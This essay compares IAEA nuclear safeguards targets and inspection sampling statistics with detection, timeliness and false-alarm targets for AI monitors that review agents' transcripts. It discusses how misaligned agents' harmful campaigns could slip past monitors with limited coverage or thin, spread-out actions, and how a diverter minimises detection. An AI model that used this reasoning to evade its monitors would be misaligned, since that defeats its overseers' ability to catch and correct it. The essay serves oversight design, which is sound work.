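# Detection and timeliness targets for monitors of AI agents: what nuclear safeguards can and cannot supply

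## What a monitoring target has to specify

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction. Companies that run them increasingly use other AI models as monitors, which review an agent's actions and flag the suspicious ones. A monitoring target states how much harmful behaviour a monitor may miss and how soon it has to catch the rest. AI developers have no accepted target of this kind, but nuclear inspectors do. Since the late 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, has planned its inspections around a quantity of material, a detection time, a detection probability and a false alarm probability.

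### What nuclear inspectors verify

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep their promises about nuclear material. Most of those promises come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Inspectors in these countries look for diversion, the secret removal of nuclear material from peaceful use.

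The inspected party is a government, and its own people do most of the bookkeeping. Plant operators measure and record their nuclear material, and reports go to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, usually through the government. Inspectors, who never work in their own countries, visit to compare the records with the material actually there. Cameras and seals provide some monitoring between visits. A broken seal shows that someone may have moved material while no inspector was present.

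The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists two purposes for safeguards. They are meant to assure other countries that a state is keeping its word, and to use the risk of early detection to deter a state from breaking it. *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983), a booklet for general readers, explains that the agency cannot physically prevent a breach. It can report one to its members and to the United Nations Security Council, and governments then decide what to do. Detection therefore has to come early enough for them to act.

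Nuclear material suits this kind of accounting unusually well because instruments can detect most of it easily and measure it accurately, unlike conventional explosives, poison gases or bacteria. Even so, inspectors cannot check everything. At many reactors the fuel comes in solid assemblies that an inspector can count, but other plants handle powders, solutions and gases, which cannot be measured without some error. In 1983 the IAEA put this error at around 1 per cent of the material measured, which at a large plant can be more than a bomb requires. A proper stocktaking would help, but it requires shutting down the process and cleaning out the equipment, which most operators were reluctant to do more than once or twice a year.

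The IAEA's powers and budget set further limits. At the time, inspectors had no right to search a country for sites its government had not reported, and some governments refused inspectors of particular nationalities. The agency and the state agree on a number of inspection days for each facility. By 1981 the agency was carrying out about 54 per cent of them, up from 39 per cent in 1979.

The workload has grown a great deal since. For 2024 the IAEA counted more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of little more than two per place. Equipment provides some of the monitoring between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports the agency's 2025 figures as nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

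Inspectors measure a random sample of items and accept some chance of missing a diversion. How many items they need depends on how much material there is, how accurately they can measure it, and three things that somebody has to decide: the size of diversion worth catching, the chance of catching it, and the acceptable rate of false alarms. Nobody can say whether an inspection plan is adequate until those decisions are made.

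### What AI agents and their monitors do

A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an agent can edit files, run programs, send messages or move money through the digital tools its operator has connected to it. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, starts from this difference. An agent's bad action does harm directly, whereas a bad answer does harm only if someone relies on it. Agents are also acting more. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, as opposed to looking things up, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of the tools agents use.

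Much of the concern is about agents inside AI companies, where they write code, run experiments and help to train the next models. An agent there whose goals differ from those its developer intended would be well placed to do damage. Monitors handle the agent activity that human staff don't review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff at such companies review less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity, and cites a figure of roughly 30,000 agents at work at any one time at Anthropic.

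*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the usual arrangement. A monitor reads the transcript of an agent's work and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is a real concern and decide what to do. To measure how well the monitor performs, companies construct transcripts containing the sort of harmful actions they fear and count how many the monitor flags. These test attacks, which GovAI calls "synthetic attacks", are necessary because real attacks are hopefully too rare to count.

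Unlike a nuclear inspector, an AI monitor could in principle look at everything, but cost limits what it can cover. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Keeping and processing a record of every reasoning step, tool use and exchange with another agent becomes impractical, and the data are held by several firms that do not share them. They recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher, and point to a design in which a simple check runs on all traffic and a more intensive one runs only on what the first check flags. Coverage, the share of agent activity that the monitor sees at all, is therefore a spending decision, as the number of inspection days is for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

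### Reviewing afterwards or approving beforehand

In the arrangement GovAI describes, the monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. This doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't prevent the harm from the first bad action, only limit what follows. The quantity to watch is the response lag, the time from a harmful action to the moment someone stops the agent. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data, and two hours passed before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. Whether two hours is good or bad depends on what someone could have done with the data in that time.

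The alternative is to hold each action until a monitor or a person approves it. This prevents any harmful action that the monitor recognises, but it also delays every harmless one, and a false alarm blocks legitimate work instead of just giving a reviewer more to read. People are slow to approve actions. Pistillo and colleagues quote a statement from Anthropic that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time idle, waiting for human input. Automated approval would be quicker, but perhaps not yet quick enough. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor OpenAI runs on its internal coding agents works after the fact, and that lower delay could eventually allow checks before an action. An intermediate option is a monitor that follows the agent as it works and halts it partway, which may prevent the later steps of a task but not the first.

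A company can use different monitoring methods for different actions. Partnership on AI proposes that the need for real-time control should rise with an action's stakes and with how hard it is to undo. Bank transfers, deleted records and sent emails are hard to undo, so it would make sense to hold a transfer, for example, until it has been checked. Transcripts from a test environment, where mistakes are easier to undo, could be read later.

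Nuclear inspectors work almost entirely after the fact, but they have something similar for irreversible steps. The IAEA's glossary describes systems that compare a plant operator's declarations with data from safeguards instruments in near real time. If the two match, the operator receives notice that the next step may go ahead. The glossary's example is welding a canister of spent fuel before long-term storage.

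### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can miss harmful behaviour, or raise a false alarm by flagging innocent behaviour. Statisticians and nuclear inspectors write the probability of a miss as β and the probability of a false alarm as α. The detection probability is 1 − β.

An invented example shows why the two conflict. Suppose a monitor gives every transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and a company tries it on 20 test attacks and 1,000 harmless transcripts. The company must choose the score that triggers an alarm.

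| Alarm at a score of | Test attacks missed, of 20 | Harmless transcripts flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 8 (β = 40%) | 5 (α = 0.5%) |
| 6 or more | 2 (β = 10%) | 40 (α = 4%) |
| 4 or more | 1 (β = 5%) | 150 (α = 15%) |

The company would like 1 miss and 5 false alarms, but no row has that combination, because some harmless transcripts look more suspicious than some harmful ones. An agent that copies a customer database because someone asked for a backup leaves much the same record as an agent that copies it to steal it. Where the scores of harmless and harmful transcripts overlap, moving the alarm line reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a monitor that separates the two groups better, or more evidence about each case. The same is true of a nuclear stocktaking, where a real loss and a run of measurement errors can produce the same gap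 in the books.

Percentages also don't show how much work false alarms create. If the company's agents produce a million transcripts a week and ten of them are harmful, a monitor with the rates in the middle row of the table would catch nine and raise about 40,000 false alarms. A reviewer would read more than 4,000 harmless transcripts for every harmful one caught. Too many false alarms eventually cause reviewers to miss real problems. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter.

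Checking each alarm again reduces false alarms. The IAEA's final false alarm probability is far lower than the one it designs its samples around, because inspectors follow up every anomaly and rule out innocent causes before drawing a conclusion. AI companies likewise put further filters between the monitor and the human reviewer. But these filters can discard true alarms as well as false ones, which is why GovAI objects to Anthropic reporting how often its monitors flag test attacks without reporting how many of those flags reach a person.

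### What "the monitor catches 90 per cent" leaves open

A monitoring target first has to specify its unit. If a company announces that its monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful behaviour, it could mean 90 per cent of single actions or 90 per cent of campaigns, where a campaign is a series of harmful actions that together cause the harm the monitor is meant to prevent. Nuclear safeguards have a similar distinction between abrupt diversion, in which a state takes enough material for a bomb all at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes that much in many small amounts over time.

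A monitor's detection probability can differ greatly depending on whether the unit is a single action or a whole campaign. Suppose a monitor has a 20 per cent chance of flagging any single harmful action. If each action is an independent chance of detection, a campaign of ten actions escapes with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the monitor catches about 89 per cent of such campaigns. Independence is a generous assumption, though. A monitor that misses the first action because it does not recognise that kind of harm will probably miss the other nine too, and in the worst case it catches only 20 per cent of campaigns. The chance of catching every campaign also falls as the number of campaigns grows. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of campaigns and agents attempt ten separate ones, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

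A detection probability also means little unless the target specifies the smallest violation it applies to. A monitor that catches nine in ten thefts of a whole database may catch few thefts of a single file. Similarly, safeguards inspectors who aim to detect a large diversion can still detect a smaller one, but with a lower probability. GovAI makes a related criticism of OpenAI's finding that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees notice only obvious cases, the finding shows only that the monitor catches those.

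A target also has to specify how quickly a violation must be detected. In the earlier example, the monitor has a 20 per cent chance of catching each of ten actions, which gives an 89 per cent chance of detecting the campaign. If the third action does the damage, only the first three chances count, and the detection probability falls to 49 per cent. Even then, a flag may be useless if it waits over a weekend for a reviewer. How short the deadline has to be depends on the violation. The IAEA wanted short detection times mainly because of abrupt diversion. A state that removes material little by little needs a long time to collect enough for a bomb, so inspectors have longer to notice.

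The announcement also needs to state a false alarm rate, because a monitor could catch every campaign by flagging every transcript, and it needs to state coverage. If a monitor covers 60 per cent of campaigns and catches 90 per cent of those, it catches 54 per cent overall. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators with employee-like access check whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they flag harm reliably, and whether anyone reviews the flags properly.

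A complete target for a monitor would therefore be something like "detect any campaign large enough to cause a stated harm, across all agent activity, within a stated time and with at least a stated probability, while flagging no more than a stated share of harmless work." The IAEA's targets have this form. They set a required probability of detecting, within a given period, the diversion of one "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. Such targets matter in disputes. The IAEA (2025) describes a July 2025 letter that reminded Iran of the agency's one-month goal for detecting the diversion of that much highly enriched uranium.

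In 1983 the IAEA wrote that nobody could deduce these figures from physical or technical axioms, and that policy had a part in choosing them. Two of them do have a physical basis. The quantity comes from how much material a bomb requires, and the detection time comes from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The two probabilities are judgements about what would deter a government and what inspectors have the resources to do. The question is whether the same method can set these figures for monitors of AI agents. It would start from a harm, work back to the smallest campaign that could cause it and the time that campaign would take, and then settle on a tolerable rate of misses and false alarms.

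## How the safeguards numbers were chosen, 1967 to 1987

A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiates a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements all follow one model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), whose text dates from 1970 and 1971 and is better known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 28, inspectors should achieve "timely detection" if a state diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and should deter states from trying "by the risk of early detection". These phrases come without figures, so a government could sign without knowing how much missing plutonium would count as significant, or whether "timely" meant a week or a year.

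Other paragraphs limited the choice of figures but did not set them. Inspectors must avoid undue interference with how plants run and ask for only the minimum information they need. They should use random sampling to keep costs down, and concentrate on material that someone could readily turn into weapons. At the end, the IAEA must state how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area and how accurate that figure is.

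Paragraph 28 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", a phrase the IAEA called very important in a 1980 account of its methods. Because of this phrase, inspectors do not have to show that anyone meant to build a bomb with the missing material. A similar rule would help people who review the work of AI agents, because it is far easier to establish that an agent copied a database without permission than to establish why.

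### Who proposed the figures

Large nuclear industries came under the new agreements only in the second half of the 1970s, after five western European countries, including West Germany and Italy, ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan followed in 1976. From 1977 the IAEA also summarised its inspectors' conclusions in a report to its Board of Governors, and it had to decide what counted as a good result. According to a 1977 IAEA article, outside consultants were helping its staff to formulate criteria for evaluating the inspection reports. These consultants were the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI).

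In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the physicist Thomas Cochran, a long-standing critic of the IAEA's figures, writes that SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and found four terms that needed numbers: significant quantities, timely detection, the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it sent the IAEA's director of safeguards an estimate for each. SAGSI carefully described these as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

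According to the IAEA's 1980 account, SAGSI "confirmed on a preliminary basis" quantities that the agency's staff were already using. The group seems to have contributed more on timing, where it estimated the conversion times and recommended a rule for deriving detection times from them.

*Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards* (Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough, 1978) explains why the staff wanted numbers. They hoped technical criteria would define adequate safeguards, give a quantitative basis for designing and assessing them, and let plant operators and governments anticipate what inspections would involve.

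The main figures in 1980 depended on the material. Uranium-235 is a form of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. It makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment plants raise that share. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched at 20 per cent uranium-235 or more, and low enriched below that. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which forms inside reactors.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
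|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched and natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | About a year |

The two probabilities did not vary in this way. The IAEA aimed for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent and a false alarm probability below 5 per cent.

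### Where the kilograms came from

The 8 and 25 kilogram figures come from an annex about money in the United Nations' *Effects of the Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). The UN General Assembly asked for the report in December 1966, to cover the effects of nuclear weapons and what acquiring them would mean for a country's security and economy. Twelve experts, including an American, a Russian and an Indian, delivered it in October 1967.

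To estimate the cost of a weapons programme, the experts needed to know how much material a country would have to produce. Using figures from a Swedish study made for the report, they estimated that one warhead of around 20 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would need some 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or some 8 kilograms of plutonium. Ten warheads over ten years would therefore take 80 kilograms of plutonium, and they put the cost of the whole programme at about $11 million a year.

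The IAEA adopted these figures as "threshold amounts", the material needed for a single explosive device. According to its 1983 booklet, they include material unavoidably lost in manufacturing, so they are larger than the critical mass, the minimum needed for an explosive chain reaction. The UN experts had not mentioned losses when they gave the two figures, so this explanation may be the IAEA's own.

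The threshold amounts are based on nearly ideal bomb material, but plants mostly hold less suitable material. The UN figure was for plutonium that was 95 per cent plutonium-239, the form bomb makers prefer. The IAEA applied the same 8 kilograms to almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes. For highly enriched uranium it counted only the uranium-235, so one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 20 per cent weighed 125 kilograms. The IAEA also set 8 kilograms for uranium-233, a third possible bomb material. The UN experts knew of nobody who had used uranium-233 in a weapon and left it out of their cost estimates, so the IAEA's number cannot have come from those estimates.

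The 75 kilogram figure for low enriched uranium is harder to reconstruct. To make a bomb from this material, a state has to enrich it further or put it in a reactor to make plutonium, and the definition of a significant quantity allows for "any conversion process involved". Enrichment leaves some uranium-235 behind in the waste, so the figure ought to be higher than 25 kilograms, but it is less clear why it should be three times as high.

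The IAEA observes that about ten tonnes of natural uranium contain 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The UN experts estimated that an American enrichment plant extracted 4.5 grams of uranium-235 from each kilogram of natural uranium. At that rate, ten tonnes would yield 45 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly enough for two bombs by the IAEA's count. A state would get more if it started with uranium already enriched to just under 20 per cent. Cochran calculates that 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in that form would yield almost 80 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, enough for three bombs.

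Seventy-five kilograms is therefore a lenient estimate of what one bomb takes. That is easier to defend here than it would be for plutonium, because the state still needs an enrichment plant or a reactor, and somebody may notice what it is doing there.

Even the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium depend on who is building the bomb. The IAEA's figures are for a country's first bomb, made without much experience. In 1983 the agency conceded that countries with nuclear weapons could use "highly sophisticated techniques" to build one with significantly less material, but it set those cases aside. Critics later argued that a beginner could also build one with far less.

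The IAEA also warned against reading political meaning into the quantity, because a failure to account for 8 kilograms of plutonium might have considerable repercussions in one country and matter much less in another.

### Where the deadlines came from

SAGSI estimated its conversion times for a state that lacks only the nuclear metal. Such a state has already set up its secret workshops, practised on dummy parts, and built and tested the rest of the bomb. The estimates exclude the time needed to move the material to the workshop and to assemble the finished weapon.

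Some historical evidence supports the shortest of these times, the IAEA's seven to ten days. Cochran reconstructed the last weeks of work on the Hiroshima bomb, which used highly enriched uranium. By 14 July 1945 the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had produced only about 3 kilograms more than the bomb contained. The last finished parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Allowing two days to carry the metal from Tennessee to Los Alamos, Cochran concludes that the laboratory there shaped the last parts in nine days or less. The IAEA's estimate therefore looks reasonable for a state that makes careful preparations.

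SAGSI recommended that the detection time, the time inspectors should take to notice a diversion, correspond to the conversion time "in order of magnitude". The IAEA took this to mean a factor of one to three. For plutonium metal, a detection time of a week to a month would fit. In 1983 the IAEA aimed for two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Its later timeliness goals were one month for these materials, three months if they were in irradiated fuel, and one year for low enriched and natural uranium.

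Cochran finds it puzzling that the goal for metal is a month when the conversion time is seven to ten days. The factor of three would account for the difference, since three times ten days is about a month. But the IAEA gives no reason for choosing three in its explanation of the rule.

The rule can leave other governments no time to act before a state finishes shaping the metal. If the state needs ten days to shape it and inspectors need ten days to notice that it is missing, the alarm comes just as the state finishes. If the inspectors need thirty days, the alarm comes twenty days after that. Any target that only matches the violator's speed has this problem, because the people who receive the alarm also need time to respond. A developer setting a deadline for an AI monitor would have to subtract that response time from the deadline.

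The IAEA accepted this partly because it thought abrupt diversion was improbable. A state that seized several bombs' worth of material would know that inspectors would discover the loss by the next stocktaking, and it could instead leave the treaty legally on three months' notice. The IAEA thought protracted diversion was more likely, though still not very likely, and inspectors have longer to notice it.

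*The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described a broad range of views among specialists, who still disagreed on how to define timeliness and how much of it safeguards required. Jennekens headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time.

### Where the percentages came from

Neither INFCIRC/153 nor the older rules for countries outside the treaty mention a probability of detection, but the IAEA decided that both implied one. In 1980 it usually sought a probability of 90 per cent or higher, most often 95 per cent.

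The IAEA chose these percentages by judgement rather than by calculation. According to the 1983 booklet, the aim was a probability of detection high enough to deter a state from diverting material and to reassure everyone else. But whether a government is deterred depends on how large it perceives the risk of detection to be and what penalty other countries would impose if it were caught, and the IAEA could not know either. How much assurance the rest of the world needs was "also a matter of judgement".

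Deterrence may have been the less important of the two aims. The IAEA wrote in 1985 that the risk of early detection was relevant "in very few cases, if any, in reality", and compared itself to an international auditor. If nearly every state keeps its promises, nearly every alarm is false, and an agency that accuses innocent governments will not reassure anyone.

The 5 per cent limit on false alarms would not have been low enough without follow-up investigation. In 1982 the IAEA inspected about 500 facilities. If each had undergone a single test with a 5 per cent false alarm probability, chance alone would have produced about 25 alarms that year. The IAEA found many anomalies every year and resolved all of them by investigation. Most were minor, and the usual causes were printing errors, problems of interpretation, measurement errors and faulty instruments. The IAEA's booklet gives no reason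 for choosing 5 per cent, which is also the customary threshold in many other kinds of statistical testing.

Inspectors can calculate a detection probability for material accounting from the number of samples and the accuracy of the measurements, but in 1983 they had no satisfactory way to calculate what cameras and seals added. Most plants used both methods, so nobody could give an overall detection probability for a typical plant. An AI developer is likely to have the same difficulty if it combines a monitor with access limits for its agents and reports from staff. It can measure what percentage of constructed attacks the monitor detects, but that figure will not include what the access limits and staff reports add.

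The IAEA's remark that its parameters "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" therefore applies most fully to the two probabilities, which, unlike the quantity and the conversion time, have no physical basis. SAGSI could have recommended a detection probability of 80 or 99 per cent without contradicting any measurement.

### Detection goals and inspection goals

The IAEA called its four figures "detection goals" and used them to derive an inspection goal for each plant, which inspectors there worked toward in practice. The inspection goal took account of how accurately they could measure the material, how much of it passed through the plant and in what form, and what they could reasonably ask of the operator.

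Where inspectors could count solid objects, the inspection goal was often stricter than the detection goal. At a typical research reactor, they aimed to detect a single missing fuel assembly, which normally held no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium, about a sixtieth of a significant quantity. At an ordinary power reactor, a single assembly held at most about half a significant quantity of plutonium. Counting takes little effort, and an inspector who is already counting assemblies gains nothing by tolerating a missing one.

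Measurement error made it harder to detect the loss of one significant quantity at plants that handled powders, liquids and gases. An error of around 1 per cent amounts to one significant quantity when a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium, or makes fuel from about 250 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3 per cent. At a few such fuel plants the IAEA set an inspection goal of up to five significant quantities, or 375 kilograms of uranium-235. It thought it unreasonable to set a target that was technically unachievable. It also argued that a state that diverted this uranium would have to enrich it or irradiate it in a reactor, which would give inspectors more chances to detect the diversion.

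In 1983, none of the large plants that processed plutonium or highly enriched uranium was under safeguards, and most were in countries that already had nuclear weapons, so the IAEA had not yet faced the hardest cases. At all but one of the smaller plants under safeguards, inspectors could meet a goal of one significant quantity, though sometimes with difficulty.

Practical limits also forced compromises on deadlines. A full stocktaking often takes longer than seven to ten days, so a plant that tried to do one at that interval would never produce anything. The IAEA thought no plant could manage more than four a year, so stocktaking alone could not detect a loss in less than about three months. To detect losses sooner, inspectors used seals and cameras for material that stays in one place. They reviewed the film from spent fuel ponds every two to three months, which was soon enough for irradiated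 fuel. For material moving through a plant, they relied on frequent partial stocktakings, and at some larger plants an inspector was always present.

Because each plant had its own goal, a state could also take slightly less than the goal amount from each of many plants and collect a large total. The IAEA considered this scheme unattractive to a state, because staff at many plants would have to work together. To guard against it, inspectors would have needed controls as intrusive as those countries use against theft at home, and the IAEA did not believe governments would accept them.

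It is reasonable to adjust a goal to what instruments can do, as long as the original goal remains visible. Because the IAEA kept both the original goal and the adjusted one, anyone could see that some fuel plants fell short of the original by a factor of five. If an AI developer reports only how well its monitor performs, readers can't tell how that performance compares with the original goal.

Safeguards practice still varied in the late 1980s. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, Larrimore recalls that when Jennekens took over the safeguards department in 1987, he saw a need for more consistency around the world and set up a project to write uniform criteria. Larrimore was the project's technical secretary. The work took three years, and the criteria took effect in 1991. In 2009, Larrimore wrote that the underlying significant quantities, detection probabilities and timeliness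 goals still largely determined how the IAEA carried out safeguards.

### The American rules against theft by insiders

The United States imposes on its own nuclear companies the kind of regime that the IAEA thought governments would reject. That regime guards against employees who might steal material from the plant. A national system may treat quite small amounts as significant, for instance because plutonium is highly toxic, whereas the IAEA looks for enough to make a bomb.

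Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, set out the American quantities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, applies its strictest rules to any company that holds a "formula quantity". A company calculates whether it does by adding up its material in grams, counting only uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more:

uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium) ≥ 5,000

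Five kilograms of uranium-235 is enough, as is 2 kilograms of plutonium, or a mixture such as 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 with 1 kilogram of plutonium. The uranium-only amount is a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantity for uranium-235, and the plutonium-only amount is a quarter of its significant quantity for plutonium.

The Department of Energy, which runs the government's own nuclear sites, also considers the material's form. Its strictest rules begin at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in metal that someone could use directly. For oxides and solutions, they begin at 6 kilograms of plutonium or 20 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the IAEA's figures.

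The commission's rules on detecting losses are in 10 CFR Part 74, which it reformed in 1987. They have the same elements as the IAEA's goals. A company with a formula quantity must monitor each step of its process with a statistical test that has at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting an abrupt loss of that much material. It must detect the loss within three working days if the material is directly usable in a bomb and easy to carry off, or within seven days if the material is less attractive to a thief. The company must also look for patterns in small discrepancies, which could mean that someone is stealing a little at a time.

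After an alarm, Part 74 requires the company to find the cause within a period the commission has approved. If the alarm points to the loss of a full formula quantity, the company must notify the commission within 24 hours. In that case it must also suspend the processing involved while it investigates, unless stopping would make the alarm harder to resolve. The commission's stated objectives include determining quickly whether a loss is real and producing information that would help recover the material.

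The American rules require about the same detection probability as the IAEA, but they are stricter about the quantity and much stricter about time, allowing three working days instead of two to three weeks. Part of the reason must be that a regulator can demand more of a company than the IAEA can of a government. The commission can make monitoring a condition of the company's licence, and if something goes missing, the police can search for it. The IAEA's inspectors need the government's consent even to be assigned to a country, and under INFCIRC/153 they have to keep inconvenience to a minimum.

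An AI developer monitoring its own agents is in much the same position as the American company. The agents run on systems the developer controls, using access it gave them. Like an employee, an agent has legitimate work to do, and a harmful action can look like part of that work. The developer keeps the records and can stop an agent without negotiating with anyone, so it has little reason to settle for deadlines that the IAEA accepted because the agency could not shut down somebody else's plant. The duty to resolve alarms would also carry over well. A developer could be required to find the cause of each serious alarm within a fixed time and to pause the agent until it does. That would be a stricter test than reporting how many constructed attacks its monitor flags.

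The comparison is weaker on who sets the rules. The American company must meet figures chosen by a regulator and tell that regulator about alarms it cannot explain. AI developers have mostly chosen their own figures, where they have any. A developer that pauses its agents loses working time, so it has an incentive to accept an innocent explanation for an alarm too readily.

In 1980 the IAEA pointed out that governments, as well as plant operators or individuals, could divert material, and that inspectors therefore had to verify a government's information independently. Like the IAEA, an outside evaluator of an AI developer would depend on records kept by the organisation it was inspecting and on whatever access that organisation had agreed to. The developer needs a target for how quickly it catches its agents misbehaving, and the evaluator needs a separate target for how quickly it would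 notice that the developer had stopped investigating its alarms.

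## From target to inspection plan: the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s

An inspector who visits a plutonium store with a target of a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of 8 kilograms still has to decide how many containers to open. Statisticians turned such targets into working rules, which the IAEA (1982) set out in a volume of its *Safeguards Technical Manual*. John Jaech of the fuel company Exxon Nuclear and Rudolf Avenhaus of the German armed forces' university in Munich did much of the work on it.

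The rules resemble factory quality control, which judges a batch by testing a few items. But quality control has no adversary, as Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) point out in *Inspection Games over Time*. Factory faults occur by chance, whereas a state that diverts material chooses where to take it from. Jaech and Avenhaus therefore planned as though every false record were deliberate and the state had picked the scheme inspectors were least likely to discover.

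### How many containers to check

Suppose a store has 400 containers, each recorded as holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kilograms, one significant quantity, can empty four containers and leave the records unchanged. It has no reason to take half the contents of eight containers instead, because an inspector would then be more likely to pick one it had tampered with.

The inspector picks n of the N containers at random and tests each one. A single empty container counts as detection. Any given empty container escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so if the state has emptied d of them, they all escape with a probability of about

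β = (1 − n/N)^d

Solving for n gives the number of containers to test:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

With 400 containers, four of them empty, and a miss probability of 10 per cent, the sample size n is about 175. If each container held only 0.4 kilograms, the state would have to empty 20 of them, and the inspector would need to test only about 44. Raising the detection probability from 90 to 95 per cent requires fairly few extra tests, increasing the 175 to about 211 and the 44 to about 56.

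The formula slightly overstates the number of samples needed, because an inspector never tests the same container twice. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, checked it for the IAEA against the exact probabilities. In every case relevant to safeguards, the exact calculation required at most three fewer samples.

For a given miss probability β, the sample size n depends mainly on the amount of material in the store, not the number of containers. When the sample is a small share of the store, n is roughly the number of significant quantities present multiplied by the natural logarithm of 1/β, which is 2.3 for a miss probability of 10 per cent. The store with 0.4 kilograms per container holds 160 kilograms, or 20 significant quantities, so the inspector needs to test about 46 containers. If the operator divided the same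 plutonium among 4,000 containers, the inspector would still need to test about 46. In one of the manual's examples, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kilograms of low enriched uranium. Testing 470 of them, less than 4 per cent, gives a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kilograms. The same reasoning would apply to a monitor that reads only a sample of AI agents' transcripts.

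A state could also spread its diversion over several stores, taking less than the goal amount from each. This does not improve its chance of escaping detection if inspectors choose each store's sample as though the whole amount were missing there. A state that takes a fraction f of the goal amount from one store escapes detection there with probability β^f. The fractions add up to one, so the probabilities multiply to β. The manual gives the example of a uranium plant with a goal of 1,500 kilograms and a miss probability of 5 per cent. If the state takes 400, 1,000 and 100 kilograms from three groups of containers, its chances of escaping detection in each are 45, 14 and 81 per cent respectively, and its chance of escaping in all three is 4.9 per cent.

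Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that the formula treats every item in a group as equally heavy, which is rarely quite true. If some of the 400 containers held 4 kilograms, a state would need only two of those, and a sample of 175 would miss both about 32 per cent of the time. Inspectors can reduce this risk by grouping containers of similar weight and sampling each group separately.

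### Taking a little from many containers

The calculation so far assumes that an inspector who tests a falsified container will recognise that it has been falsified. That is easy if the container is empty. The quick tests in the manual include tipping a container to feel whether it is about its recorded weight, and holding an instrument up to it to check whether the uranium has roughly the right enrichment. A state that knows about these tests can take little enough from each container to pass them.

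Inspectors respond with a smaller number of accurate measurements, which usually means weighing the container and sending a sample to a laboratory. Suppose the quick test catches any shortfall above 20 per cent. In the store with 2 kilograms per container, the state can take 0.4 kilograms from each without failing the quick test, so it has to tamper with 20 containers to collect 8 kilograms. Applying the formula to those 20 gives the number of accurate measurements needed, about 44, while the quick test would still be run on about 175 containers. At the uranium plant with 12,000 containers, the inspector would run the quick test on 470 and measure 96 accurately.

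The 20 per cent comes from a deliberately cautious rule. The manual treats a quick test with a standard deviation of 5 per cent as certain to miss any shortfall below four times that and certain to catch any larger one. The test would actually catch some of the smaller shortfalls too. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, showed that a better approximation, still cautious, reduces the number of accurate measurements needed. Under this method too, the probability of detection depends only on the total amount falsified, not on how the state distributes it.

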